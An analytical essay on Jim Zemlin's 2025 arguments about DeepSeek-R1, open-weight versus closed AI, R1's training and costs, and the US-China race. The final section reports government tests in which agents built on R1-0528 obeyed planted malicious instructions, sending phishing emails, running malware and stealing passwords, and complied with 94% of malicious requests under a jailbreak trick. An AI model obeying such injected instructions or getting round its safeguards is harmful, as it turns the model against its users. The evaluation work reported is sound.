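# Jim Zemlin on DeepSeek: open-weight models, US-China competition and export controls

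## What Zemlin wrote about DeepSeek in 2025

Jim Zemlin is the executive director of the Linux Foundation, a US nonprofit that acts as a neutral host for open-source software projects so that competing companies can develop the same code together. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the AI model R1, and a week later US technology shares fell sharply. Zemlin responded with two posts on the foundation's website, *DeepSeek Proves It* (2025) and *We Have No Moat* (2025). He argued that R1 showed the strength of open development, that the real contest in AI was between open and closed technology, not between the United States and China, and that governments could not stop open technology from spreading. He repeated parts of this argument in speeches and interviews for the rest of the year.

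Zemlin's employer, the Linux Foundation, has a stake in the answer. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025), it serves nearly 1,500 project communities, including the Linux operating system, Kubernetes (software for running applications across many machines), PyTorch (a toolkit for building and training AI models) and the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data). Companies fund much of this through membership. The foundation forecast $311.3 million in revenue for 2025, including $133.3 million from memberships and donations. Huawei, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Microsoft have people on its board, and its members include Tencent, Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, ByteDance and the chipmaker Nvidia. DeepSeek is not listed as a member, but vLLM, a foundation project for running models efficiently, works with it on new releases. Zemlin's biography on the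 foundation's website also lists a seat on the board of the Chinese Open Source Promotion Union.

Zemlin may still be right, but he called his own view "biased". His organisation depends on cooperation between American and Chinese companies and would lose a good deal if governments ended it.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the fall in Nvidia's shares

Charles Mok, a research scholar at Stanford, writes in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* that DeepSeek began in 2023 as a side project of Liang Wenfeng, whose hedge fund used AI to make trading decisions. On 20 January 2025, the company released R1, a reasoning model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In its release notice, DeepSeek (2025) put R1 on a par with OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, in mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks. It published R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work. It also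 released six smaller models at the same time. People who did not want to run R1 themselves could pay to use DeepSeek's service, at a price that Mok puts about 90% below o1's.

DeepSeek also offered a free assistant app. By Monday 27 January it had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (2025). Investors sold AI stocks that day because they feared that a cheap Chinese model threatened the companies then leading in AI. Nvidia was the most exposed because it sells the chips those companies use to train and run their models. If a small company could match OpenAI with far less hardware, perhaps everyone would need fewer chips. Nvidia had added nearly $3 trillion in market value in three years, as McKenna (2025) noted in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap as Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*.

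Nvidia's shares fell about 17% to close at $118.50. The company lost about $589 billion in market value, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*, or $593 billion according to Reuters. It was the largest one-day loss by any company up to then. Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each fell by more than 10%, and the Nasdaq index fell by 3.1%. Nvidia's shares rose by about 9% the next day.

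### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. With the weights, the code to run the model and enough hardware, anyone can use the model without asking its developer. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. The developer of a closed model, such as o1, keeps the weights private, and other people can use the model only through the developer's service or a partner's.

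Open-source AI is a stricter category than open-weight AI. In software, "open source" means that outsiders get the source code, which lets them rebuild and change the program. Weights alone don't give them that. The Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the definition of open-source software, therefore requires developers to supply the code that produced the weights and information about the data in *The Open Source AI Definition*. The data itself can stay private, but All Things Open explains that the information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A duty to publish all the data could push developers into breaking copyright law, and it would rule out any open-source model that learned from private material such as medical data.

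R1 does not meet this standard. The European Open Source AI Index lists its pretraining data as neither specified nor documented, apart from a claim about its size. R1 is therefore an open-weight model, though both DeepSeek and Zemlin call it open source. In the second post, Zemlin mentioned that Hugging Face, which runs a large site for sharing models, was trying to recreate R1's "missing pieces", including the dataset and the training code.

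Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek used it to make its six small models, training existing models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families on worked reasoning that R1 had produced. It explicitly allowed others to do the same with R1's outputs. But distillation does not require the stronger model's weights, so anyone who can put questions to a closed model can collect its answers and train on them, whether or not its developer approves.

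### The two February posts

The foundation's website dates the first post 10 February 2025 and the second 11 February, but Zemlin probably wrote the first one earlier. In it he described the reaction in the press and markets as happening "this week", which suggests the week of 27 January. In the second post he said he had written the first "last week", and that OpenAI had released its Deep Research product a few days after it. That release was on 2 February.

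Zemlin opened the first post with what had alarmed investors. DeepSeek had rivalled o1 and Anthropic's Sonnet model "for pennies on the dollar", apparently by combining well-known techniques, without a great algorithmic breakthrough. He compared R1 with Docker, a 2013 tool that packages an application with everything it needs to run. Docker's developers mostly reorganised existing Linux features, but their tool helped set off a wave of cloud computing.

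Some observers had accused DeepSeek of free riding on Meta and Alibaba. Zemlin replied that they misunderstood open source, where everyone expects others to build on their work. DeepSeek had also given back improved Llama and Qwen models and a paper describing its methods. He credited the company with making step-by-step reasoning fifty times cheaper, "if DeepSeek's postings are accurate". He concluded that AI needs "thousands of eyes on the problem".

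He then argued that the press had misread the story in two ways. It had concluded that cheaper models would reduce spending on chips and data centres, whereas he expected cheap reasoning to raise demand. It had also treated R1 as a move in a race between two countries. Zemlin saw a struggle "between the forces of open and the forces of closed", and he thought a victory for the open side would benefit China, the United States, the big technology companies, European digital sovereignty and Nvidia. The only losers he named were some venture investors, whose start-ups had become mere features of larger products.

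Zemlin wrote briefly about governments. He said that open technology, once a community has it, "is like rain. You can't pause or stop it." He added that attempts to artificially halt scientific development had never worked for long and that AI would be no different, but he gave no example of a government that had tried and failed.

Later in the post, Zemlin hoped that open AI could become a layer connecting applications from different vendors, so that customers could swap one system for another and power would move to the people who maintain shared projects. As evidence that open development still brings benefits after three decades, he cited researchers at the University of Waterloo, who had found that changing 30 lines of Linux code could cut energy use at some data centres by up to 30%. He finished by responding to the "uninformed naysayers" who called DeepSeek a Trojan horse. He predicted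 that within a few weeks another company or laboratory would have a similar model, built with the same method and just as cheap for its performance.

Zemlin's second post is about how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. He took its title from a memo by an unnamed Google engineer, which leaked in May 2023. The engineer had argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, meaning an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy, because outside developers were solving problems that both companies still considered unsolved. Zemlin granted that open models had needed months to catch up in 2023. By February 2025, he wrote, the closed developers' lead had "shrunk to 24 hours".

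That figure is based on one product, Deep Research, which combined one of OpenAI's models with software that directed it to search the web, organise its work into steps and write up an analysis. Hugging Face released an open version a day later, and Zemlin counted five more from other developers. But he admitted that Hugging Face's version was "not yet comparable". The example also favours his case, because software that directs a model takes much less time and money to copy than the model itself.

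His other example has a similar weakness. Researchers at Stanford had turned an open-weight model into a reasoning model using 1,000 well-chosen examples, 26 minutes of training and about $30 of computing. The result came close to o1 on mathematics problems. But the $30 covered only the last step. The base model, which another developer had paid for, had cost far more, as Zemlin noted in passing. The example does support the narrower point that outsiders can add an important new ability very cheaply once a strong base model is public.

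Zemlin also explained here why he thought AI secrets would leak, which he had only asserted in the first post. He argued that researchers can use distillation to extract what a publicly available system has learned and build models as good or better, so it would be extremely hard to keep any advance "locked in a bottle." This argument is about companies protecting a product, and it applies only partly to governments. He predicted from it that if everyone has capable models, the profits will go to whoever offers the best security, ease of use and customer experience. He thought the fear of a world split between those with many AI chips and those with few was already out of date.

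### Later statements

In April, at KubeCon in London, Zemlin told reporters that DeepSeek had shown how far open source could lower the cost of training and using AI, and that the whole market could grow as a result. Computable (2025), a Dutch-language technology magazine, also reported his view that nobody who knew the field should be surprised to see an open model come from China. Chinese companies had been adopting open source since the late 1990s for economic reasons, he said, and firms such as Tencent and Alibaba now contributed heavily to Linux and Kubernetes. He said the foundation had more than a thousand member organisations, spread fairly evenly across Europe, the United States and Asia, and expressed concern about techno-nationalism. Forrester's *KubeCon 2025* (2025) also highlighted his remarks about the foundation as common ground at a time of rising trade barriers.

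Zemlin said at KubeCon + CloudNativeCon China in Hong Kong that open source is exempt from export control rules, according to Computer Weekly's *CNCF eyes open source Cuda alternative as AI's influence grows* (2025). The conference was held on 10 and 11 June, according to CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces Line Up for KubeCon + CloudNativeCon China 2025* (2025).

Also in June, a Tencent outlet published an interview with him in Chinese. Tencent had joined the Linux Foundation as a Platinum member in 2018.

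In August, at Open Source Summit Europe, Zemlin said DeepSeek had demonstrated that open models can be "equally performant", and he took OpenAI's release of its own open-weight models, gpt-oss, as confirmation. InfoQ's *Zemlin at Open Source Summit EU* reports that he attributed DeepSeek's success to China's decades-long bet on open source in both government and business. His explanation in February had focused less on China, crediting a small team and a worldwide community.

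By December, Zemlin sounded less sure that open models had caught up, writing in his annual report letter that there had been "no 'Linux' of AI models to compete with large proprietary systems". In his slides for a June 2026 keynote, *Sometimes you eat the bear. Sometimes the bear eats you*, he wrote that "Open weights without open data is half a movement" and put open models three to six months behind closed ones.

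### The three claims

Zemlin's first claim in the February posts is that open collaboration produced R1. That is true only if R1 owes its quality more to methods and models that other people had shared than to DeepSeek's own staff, money and chips.

The second is that the contest is between open and closed technology. Good open models are not enough to establish this. For Zemlin to be right, the division between open and closed must also matter more than the division between countries. The two can overlap, since a company may strengthen its own country's position by publishing its weights.

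The third claim, that governments cannot stop open technology, is most plausible for weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. A government can also act earlier, for instance through export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and DeepSeek trained on chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within those limits, as Mok describes. Zemlin named no export-control rule in either post, and he did not discuss the misuse of open models. The permanence he celebrated makes misuse harder to address, because a developer who learns that people are using a published model to do harm cannot take it back.

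## Whether DeepSeek-R1 shows the strength of open collaboration

Zemlin never set out this argument step by step, but his two posts support a version like this:

1. DeepSeek built R1 by recombining techniques that were already public.
2. It then published its method and its weights.
3. That let other developers build on R1 quickly.
4. So open collaboration works better than closed development.

Zemlin's conclusion compares open development with closed development, but the argument leading to it describes only open development. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, four months before R1, and kept its method secret. Someone could accept all of Zemlin's facts and still think that closed companies make the discoveries and open developers spread them. To rule that out, he would have to show that DeepSeek gained something from openness that OpenAI lacked, or that open developers later overtook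 closed companies.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek released the model with a paper describing its method, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version that September. The team started from V3-Base, a language model that DeepSeek had built in 2024 and trained to predict text using 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages and e-books. V3-Base has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so it takes little computation to run for its size.

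The next step was reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training process rewards the ones that succeed. DeepSeek chose questions whose answers a program could check. The program compared the model's final answer with the known one in mathematics, and ran the model's code on test cases in coding. Training also rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer, but DeepSeek did not show it how to reason.

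For each question the model wrote 16 answers. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then scored each answer against the others:

advantage = (reward for this answer − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm makes the model more likely to write answers like the right ones, but limits how much the model can change in one step. An older method, PPO, needs a second model of similar size to estimate how well an answer is going. GRPO doesn't need this second model, so it uses less computing power.

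If all 16 answers are wrong, the model has nothing to learn from, so the base model must already succeed sometimes. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and they made no meaningful progress on the AIME, a competition for strong US high-school students. With V3-Base, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches.

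DeepSeek called the result R1-Zero. The model reasoned well, but its writing was hard to follow and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore went back to V3-Base and trained R1 from it in four stages. The table shows how the scores changed. AlpacaEval measures how often an AI judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
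|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| R1, stage 1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable worked examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1, stage 2 | Reinforcement learning, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1, stage 3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, three quarters of them reasoning | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1, final | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8% | 87.6% |

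The extra stages added little in mathematics. They improved R1's coding and made it much more pleasant to use.

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to train the smaller Qwen and Llama models. According to the supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME after training on R1's examples. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained instead with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning scored only 47.0%, so R1's outputs were more useful than its training method to a developer with a small model.

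Zemlin was partly right that the techniques were well known. Researchers elsewhere had already published work on step-by-step reasoning and on reinforcement learning for language models. DeepSeek generated its training answers with vLLM, now a Linux Foundation project, and tested its method on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. But according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, DeepSeek itself had developed most of the techniques during 2024, including GRPO and a design that reduces the memory a model needs while it answers. DeepSeek had published both, but its reuse of its own work is weak evidence for collaboration.

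Zemlin also overstated how much DeepSeek had disclosed when he said its paper fully described the process. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, had to guess how many questions and answers went into each training step. It estimated that turning V3 into R1 cost about $1 million. DeepSeek's own figure, published eight months after the model, was less than a third of that.

### The comparison with Docker

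Before Docker, companies often ran several applications on one server by giving each its own virtual machine, complete with an operating system. Containers are lighter because they share the core of the server's operating system. Linux already had the parts needed to make them, including cgroups, which limit how much memory and processor time a program can use, and namespaces, which limit how much of the rest of the machine is visible to it. Docker combined these parts in a tool that ordinary developers could use.

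Zemlin argued that a good combination can matter as much as an invention, and R1 supports him on that point. His comparison with Docker is less accurate about where R1 came from. Docker's developers relied on features that other people had added to Linux, whereas DeepSeek had made most of R1's important parts itself. Outsiders could also rebuild Docker from its source code on an ordinary computer, but rebuilding R1 from scratch would take data that DeepSeek has not published and several million dollars' worth of computing.

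### What R1 cost

Zemlin wrote that DeepSeek had made step-by-step reasoning 50 times cheaper, if its figures were accurate. A reasoning model's intermediate steps count as output, so a natural check is to compare prices per million output tokens. DeepSeek launched R1 at $2.19. VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1* noted at the time that OpenAI was charging $60 for o1. R1 was about 27 times cheaper by this measure.

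$60 ÷ $2.19 ≈ 27

The prices for new input, $15 and $0.55, give the same ratio. Only cached input, which is text the service has recently processed and can reuse, has a ratio near 50. DeepSeek charged $0.14 for it, and the price page for OpenAI's *o1* listed $7.50, a ratio of about 54. Zemlin did not explain his figure, and the price of cached input is little evidence of the cost of reasoning.

Even the 27-fold difference is in the prices charged, not the companies' costs. Epoch AI thought it came mostly from OpenAI's large profit margins, since DeepSeek was charging little more than it spent to run the model.

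DeepSeek later put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, based on 147,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. R1-Zero accounted for $202,000, creating the fine-tuning data for $10,000 and R1 itself for $82,000. The total excludes the base model, V3, and Epoch AI calculated that V3's main training run had cost about $5.3 million. The widely reported $294,000 is therefore about 5% of the combined cost. Neither figure includes salaries, overheads or the experiments that came before the final runs.

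R1 was still cheap. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* compares R1's total cost of roughly $6 million with the tens of millions that rival models are thought to have cost. But OpenAI has not published o1's training cost, so outsiders cannot calculate the ratio between the two.

### Whether others matched R1 within weeks

Zemlin had predicted that a similar model "using this method" would appear within a few weeks. In his second post, he wrote that the Stanford model, s1, had arrived "almost on cue".

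It was a poor example. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with 59,029 questions, removed those that were badly formatted or too easy, and chose 1,000 across 50 subjects. They collected worked reasoning for each from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a closed Google model, and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate it. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. They also found that adding the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop reasoning made it continue, and it often corrected its own mistakes.

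So s1 used neither R1's reinforcement learning nor R1's outputs. It also scored lower than o1 on two math benchmarks. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the original Qwen model already scored 84%, compared with 93.0% for s1 and 94.8% for o1. On the harder AIME, Qwen scored 26.7%, s1 56.7% and o1 74.4%.

R1 did help with the sequel, s1.1. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how the team replaced Gemini's reasoning with R1's, and Muennighoff and colleagues call the new model better. They also list Bespoke-32B, which its developers trained on 17,000 examples from R1. It scored 63.3% on the AIME and was available within two weeks of R1's release.

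In late January 2025, Hugging Face announced Open-R1, a project to reproduce the whole process. By late May it had completed the first of three planned steps but had not yet rebuilt R1. It had published reasoning examples generated with R1 and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter model about as good as DeepSeek's model of that size.

The best match for the prediction was QwQ-32B, which Alibaba released in early March 2025, about five weeks after Zemlin probably wrote his post. Alibaba had also used reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and it reported that this much smaller model scored 79.5% on the 2024 AIME, almost the same as R1. Zemlin was right about the timing, but it is less clear that Alibaba needed DeepSeek's paper. Alibaba had released a preview of QwQ that scored 50% in November 2024, before R1 existed.

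Researchers' work over the following months is better evidence that publication mattered. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all of 2025's work on reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. By September, people had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times. That supports Zemlin's claim that others could build on R1 quickly. But OpenAI and Google could read DeepSeek's paper too, so its influence does not show that open developers gained ground on closed ones.

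### One company or "thousands of eyes"

Zemlin's phrase "thousands of eyes" echoes an old saying in open-source software that if enough people read the code, someone will find each bug. But one company designed, paid for and trained R1, and outsiders saw it once it was finished.

DeepSeek's own engineers also did a lot to keep the cost low. Meta's open-weight Llama 3 70B took about twice as much computing to train as V3 and did much worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributed the difference to design improvements in V3 that Llama lacked. Both companies had access to the same public research, so that research alone cannot explain why DeepSeek did better.

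One could reply that collaboration does not require everyone to work on the same model. A team can learn from published papers, use free tools, test its ideas on another company's model and then publish what it finds. DeepSeek did all of this, and Zemlin credited "a small team in China" with the new approach. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the claim more modest, because closed companies also learn from public papers and use free tools. DeepSeek differed from OpenAI in sharing its results, which better explains why R1 was useful to others than why it was good.

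### The dispute over the words "open source"

By 14 February 2025, anonymous users of an online forum discussing Zemlin's first post had already pointed out that R1 does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source and is merely free to download. One quoted the definition's rules on data. Another compared the weights to a program that people can run but whose source code they cannot see. Some said that a developer must release all the training data, which the definition does not require.

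The *Nature* supplement later gave the number and type of questions used in reinforcement learning, including 26,000 in mathematics and 22,000 in science. DeepSeek has published the weights, the code for running the model and a sample of the data, but not the full training set. Zemlin has promoted a framework that allows for such partial releases by setting three levels of openness. According to Computer Weekly's *How open source is shaping AI developments*, the top level requires all the data and other components used to create a model, while the lowest accepts a description of the data. R1 would reach the lowest level at best.

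Zemlin answered this kind of criticism in September 2025, arguing that people should not reject open-weight models for falling short of a purer standard. That is reasonable for his argument about speed, since Bespoke-32B and s1.1 needed only R1's outputs. The missing training data matters more for the idea that many people can examine and improve a shared project. Outsiders can test and modify R1, but they can't trace a fault to the text that caused it or check for themselves whether DeepSeek trained it on answers from another company's model.

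### Distillation and free riding

In January 2025, within days of R1's release, media reports suggested that researchers at OpenAI believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. If so, some of R1's quality would come from a closed competitor's work.

During the review for *Nature*, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that V3-Base had been trained on web pages containing many answers written by those models, and may have indirectly gained some of their knowledge. They said they had not included those answers on purpose.

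DeepSeek also tested its method on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 existed, so the model could not have been trained on o1's reasoning. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version. The method can therefore improve reasoning without training on o1's outputs. But 22.3% is far below R1's 79.8%, and the experiment cannot show what was in R1's training data. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' replications suggested DeepSeek did not need OpenAI's examples.

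Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI restricts the use of its models to build competing ones. Zemlin's reply to the charge of "free riding" defended DeepSeek's use of Llama and Qwen, whose developers had published the weights so that others could build on them. It did not address copying from closed models, and OpenAI had given no such permission. He came closer to the issue in his second post, where he argued that distillation makes it very hard for any company to keep an advance to itself. That may well be true, but it would not support his first claim. If DeepSeek did rely on OpenAI's outputs, R1 is partly an example of how cheaply an open developer can copy a closed model once another company has built it.

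## Whether the contest is between open and closed or between the United States and China

Even if DeepSeek learned something from closed models, Zemlin could still be right about who is competing with whom. In his first post, he described a struggle over open markets rather than an arms race between the United States and China. He saw it this way because he expected open models to win and cheap AI to enlarge the market so much that both countries, the big technology companies and Nvidia would all gain.

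Both forecasts could come true without proving his point. Countries also compete for military strength and influence, where their position relative to each other is what matters. Cheap AI could make both countries richer and still leave one of them stronger. But the forecasts weaken the commercial case for a race, because a lead is worth less if competitors can soon download an equally good model.

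### How far open models trail closed ones

In February 2025 Zemlin put the closed developers' lead at 24 hours. By December 2026 it was about three months on an index designed for comparing models over time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as each leading open-weight model. On 3 December the open leader was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Fable 5.2 had since scored 368.

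The gap had been only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. It had been 130 days at R1's release and 71 days when Meta released the older Llama 3.1 405B. The gap narrows when a good open model comes out and then widens until the next one, so a single date is a poor guide to the trend.

Other evaluators have found longer delays. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the US government. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI (2026) later judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, about as capable as a six-month-old OpenAI model. The table compares these results with Raschka's and those in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

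| Evaluator | Date | What it tested | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |

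The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that are not public. Public benchmarks can overstate a model's ability if its developer tuned it for them or its training data contained the answers.

Amazon (2026) published a clear example when it released its open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, by 77.9% to 71.3%. On private tasks from Amazon's businesses, Kimi scored 58.6%, Ergo 65.4% and Opus 85.3%. Kimi also does less well with real users than expected from its index score. It came first among open-weight models but 13th overall on Agent Arena, which ranks models using more than 17,500 working sessions, according to 凤凰网's *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1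 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (2026).

The difference is also large in hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the best closed models did so in about 20 cases. Open models are catching up in this field, though. The Decoder reports that UK AISI estimates that they trail closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

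Open models trail the best closed models in quality, but a company content with last spring's best model can usually download an open one that is as good. Whether that counts as winning depends on how much customers will pay for the newest model.

### Whether models become nearly free

Zemlin hoped intelligence would become "as close to free as possible". He predicted in his second post that value would then "move up the stack", from the models to the products and services that companies build with them.

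Customers still pay the makers of closed models a great deal. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) put Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) above $65 billion in August. The writer Benjamin Todd put the combined figure for Anthropic and OpenAI at $100 billion by July.

Cloutier and colleagues think the pressure from open models is recent. In their view, nobody did economically valuable work with R1, but Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 can handle many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume OpenAI's developer service had reached in March. Closed developers have also had to cut prices. *Has the AI race shifted* (Shao and Graylin, 2026) compared DeepSeek's V4 Flash with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored one point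 higher on a common index. V4 Flash cost 60% less per task, even after OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%.

The best open models are not getting cheaper, however. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists the model at $10 per million output tokens, more than four times what DeepSeek charged for R1. It is a much better model than R1, but it has 2.8 trillion parameters, so most users will have to pay someone else to run it.

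The revenue figures leave part of Zemlin's forecast untested because they do not separate sales of model access from sales of finished products, such as coding tools and assistants. OpenAI and Anthropic sell both, and Zemlin expected value to go to the finished products.

### Whether cheaper AI raises demand for chips

Zemlin disagreed with investors who expected cheaper AI to need fewer chips. He argued that reasoning models had moved much of the work to test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while answering. A model that checks its work and tries several approaches needs more of this computing power. He also compared AI with electricity, which people put to more uses as it became cheaper.

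The argument comes down to a multiplication:

spending on answers = cost per token × tokens per answer × number of answers

If the cost per token falls to a tenth, spending rises only if the other two factors together grow more than tenfold, which is possible. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Zemlin recommended to his readers, estimated in Interconnects' *Making the U.S. the home for open-source AI* that an ordinary ChatGPT reply cost about one cent and a Deep Research report about a dollar. At those costs, replacing an ordinary reply with a report would offset a hundredfold fall in the cost per token.

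Spending did rise. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Their plans for 2026, which Fortune reported in October, add up to about $740 billion. Shao and Graylin put the figure at $1 trillion for a larger group of American technology companies.

Zemlin was right about the direction, but these figures do not show that he was right about the cause. Companies build data centres years before they know how many customers they will have. They also use the data centres to train larger closed models, which they might have done even without R1. Confirming Zemlin's explanation would require evidence that people used more AI because it became cheaper, and that the extra use outweighed the fall in cost. The volume at Fireworks comes closer, though some of its customers may have switched from closed models.

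The fall in chip shares in autumn 2026 is just as ambiguous. The main index of US-listed chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported. Reuters attributed the early November sell-off to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and political resistance to data centres. Those are doubts about whether the investment will pay off, a different fear from the one that drove down Nvidia's shares in January 2025.

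### Allies and rivals of the open-versus-closed view

Others made Zemlin's argument independently, without naming him. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in January 2025 that R1 showed open models overtaking proprietary ones, not China overtaking the United States. In April Matt Asay, who ran developer relations at the database company MongoDB, went further, saying that R1 "stopped being Chinese the minute it was released on Hugging Face", as quoted in Slashdot's *Open Source Advocate Argues DeepSeek is 'a Movement'*. He argued that tens of thousands of developers were already adapting it and similar models, and that no single country could contain them.

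One Slashdot reader objected that R1 would stop being Chinese only when somebody made a version without its bias towards the Chinese Communist Party. Another answered that developers could retrain the model to remove the bias. Both have a point, because outsiders can change R1, but until they do, they are using a model DeepSeek made under Chinese law.

Shao and Graylin defend the open-versus-closed view by arguing that Chinese companies published their weights because they had too few chips to serve the whole world themselves. Publishing let foreign cloud providers run the models and bear much of the expense, while researchers abroad helped improve them. Shao and Graylin deny that any national strategy was behind this. But if, as they say, American restrictions pushed Chinese developers into openness, the rivalry between the two countries helped create the open side of Zemlin's struggle.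 Shao and Graylin also hope that treating civilian AI as a shared good would reduce a wasteful trillion-dollar race, whereas Zemlin welcomed the prospect of more spending.

Lambert also wants open models, but he wants the United States to lead in making them. He quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who said that there would be a global open-source standard and that it should be American. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, likewise favoured openness partly for his own country's sake, and thought China should contribute to new technology instead of free riding on it. Lambert was less confident than Zemlin that open models would win. He expected them to fall behind the frontier as training costs rose, and thought R1 had come so close partly because DeepSeek released it without the long safety testing that OpenAI and Anthropic carry out.

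Goldstein and Salib (2025) reject the race in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, but they still focus on the two countries. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent ten miles away, should run. But if both runners start side by side, they should agree to call off the race, because each is as likely to die as to get rich.

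Goldstein and Salib also consider the reply that the rewards of leading in AI might grow faster than the lead itself. If a 10% advantage is worth far more than twice a 5% advantage, a side that is well ahead has good reason to extend its lead. Near a tie, the first gains are worth the least and the opponent can easily match them. They therefore propose a joint laboratory with one American and one Chinese chief executive, equal control and equal shares of the tax revenue. The laboratory would have to stay at the frontier so that neither country gained by racing in secret.

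This would spread powerful AI to only two governments, and it does not require publishing any weights. It also depends on the race being close. If CAISI is right that Chinese models are six to eight months behind, American leaders might think they are close to winning.

### "Trojan horse" fears and the tests of DeepSeek

Some critics of the open-versus-closed view think a model's origin still matters after its weights are public. Zemlin's only response to people who called DeepSeek a Trojan horse was to predict that someone else would produce a similar model. That does not answer the objection, because a competitor's success with the same method would not show whether R1 itself was safe to use.

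In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. R1-0528, an updated R1, was the most secure of the three, but it still did badly:

- Agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.
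- It complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards. The American models complied with 8%.

The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones did.

CAISI was not a neutral party, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. But the gaps it reported are large, and the American group included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, so the comparison was not simply between open and closed models.

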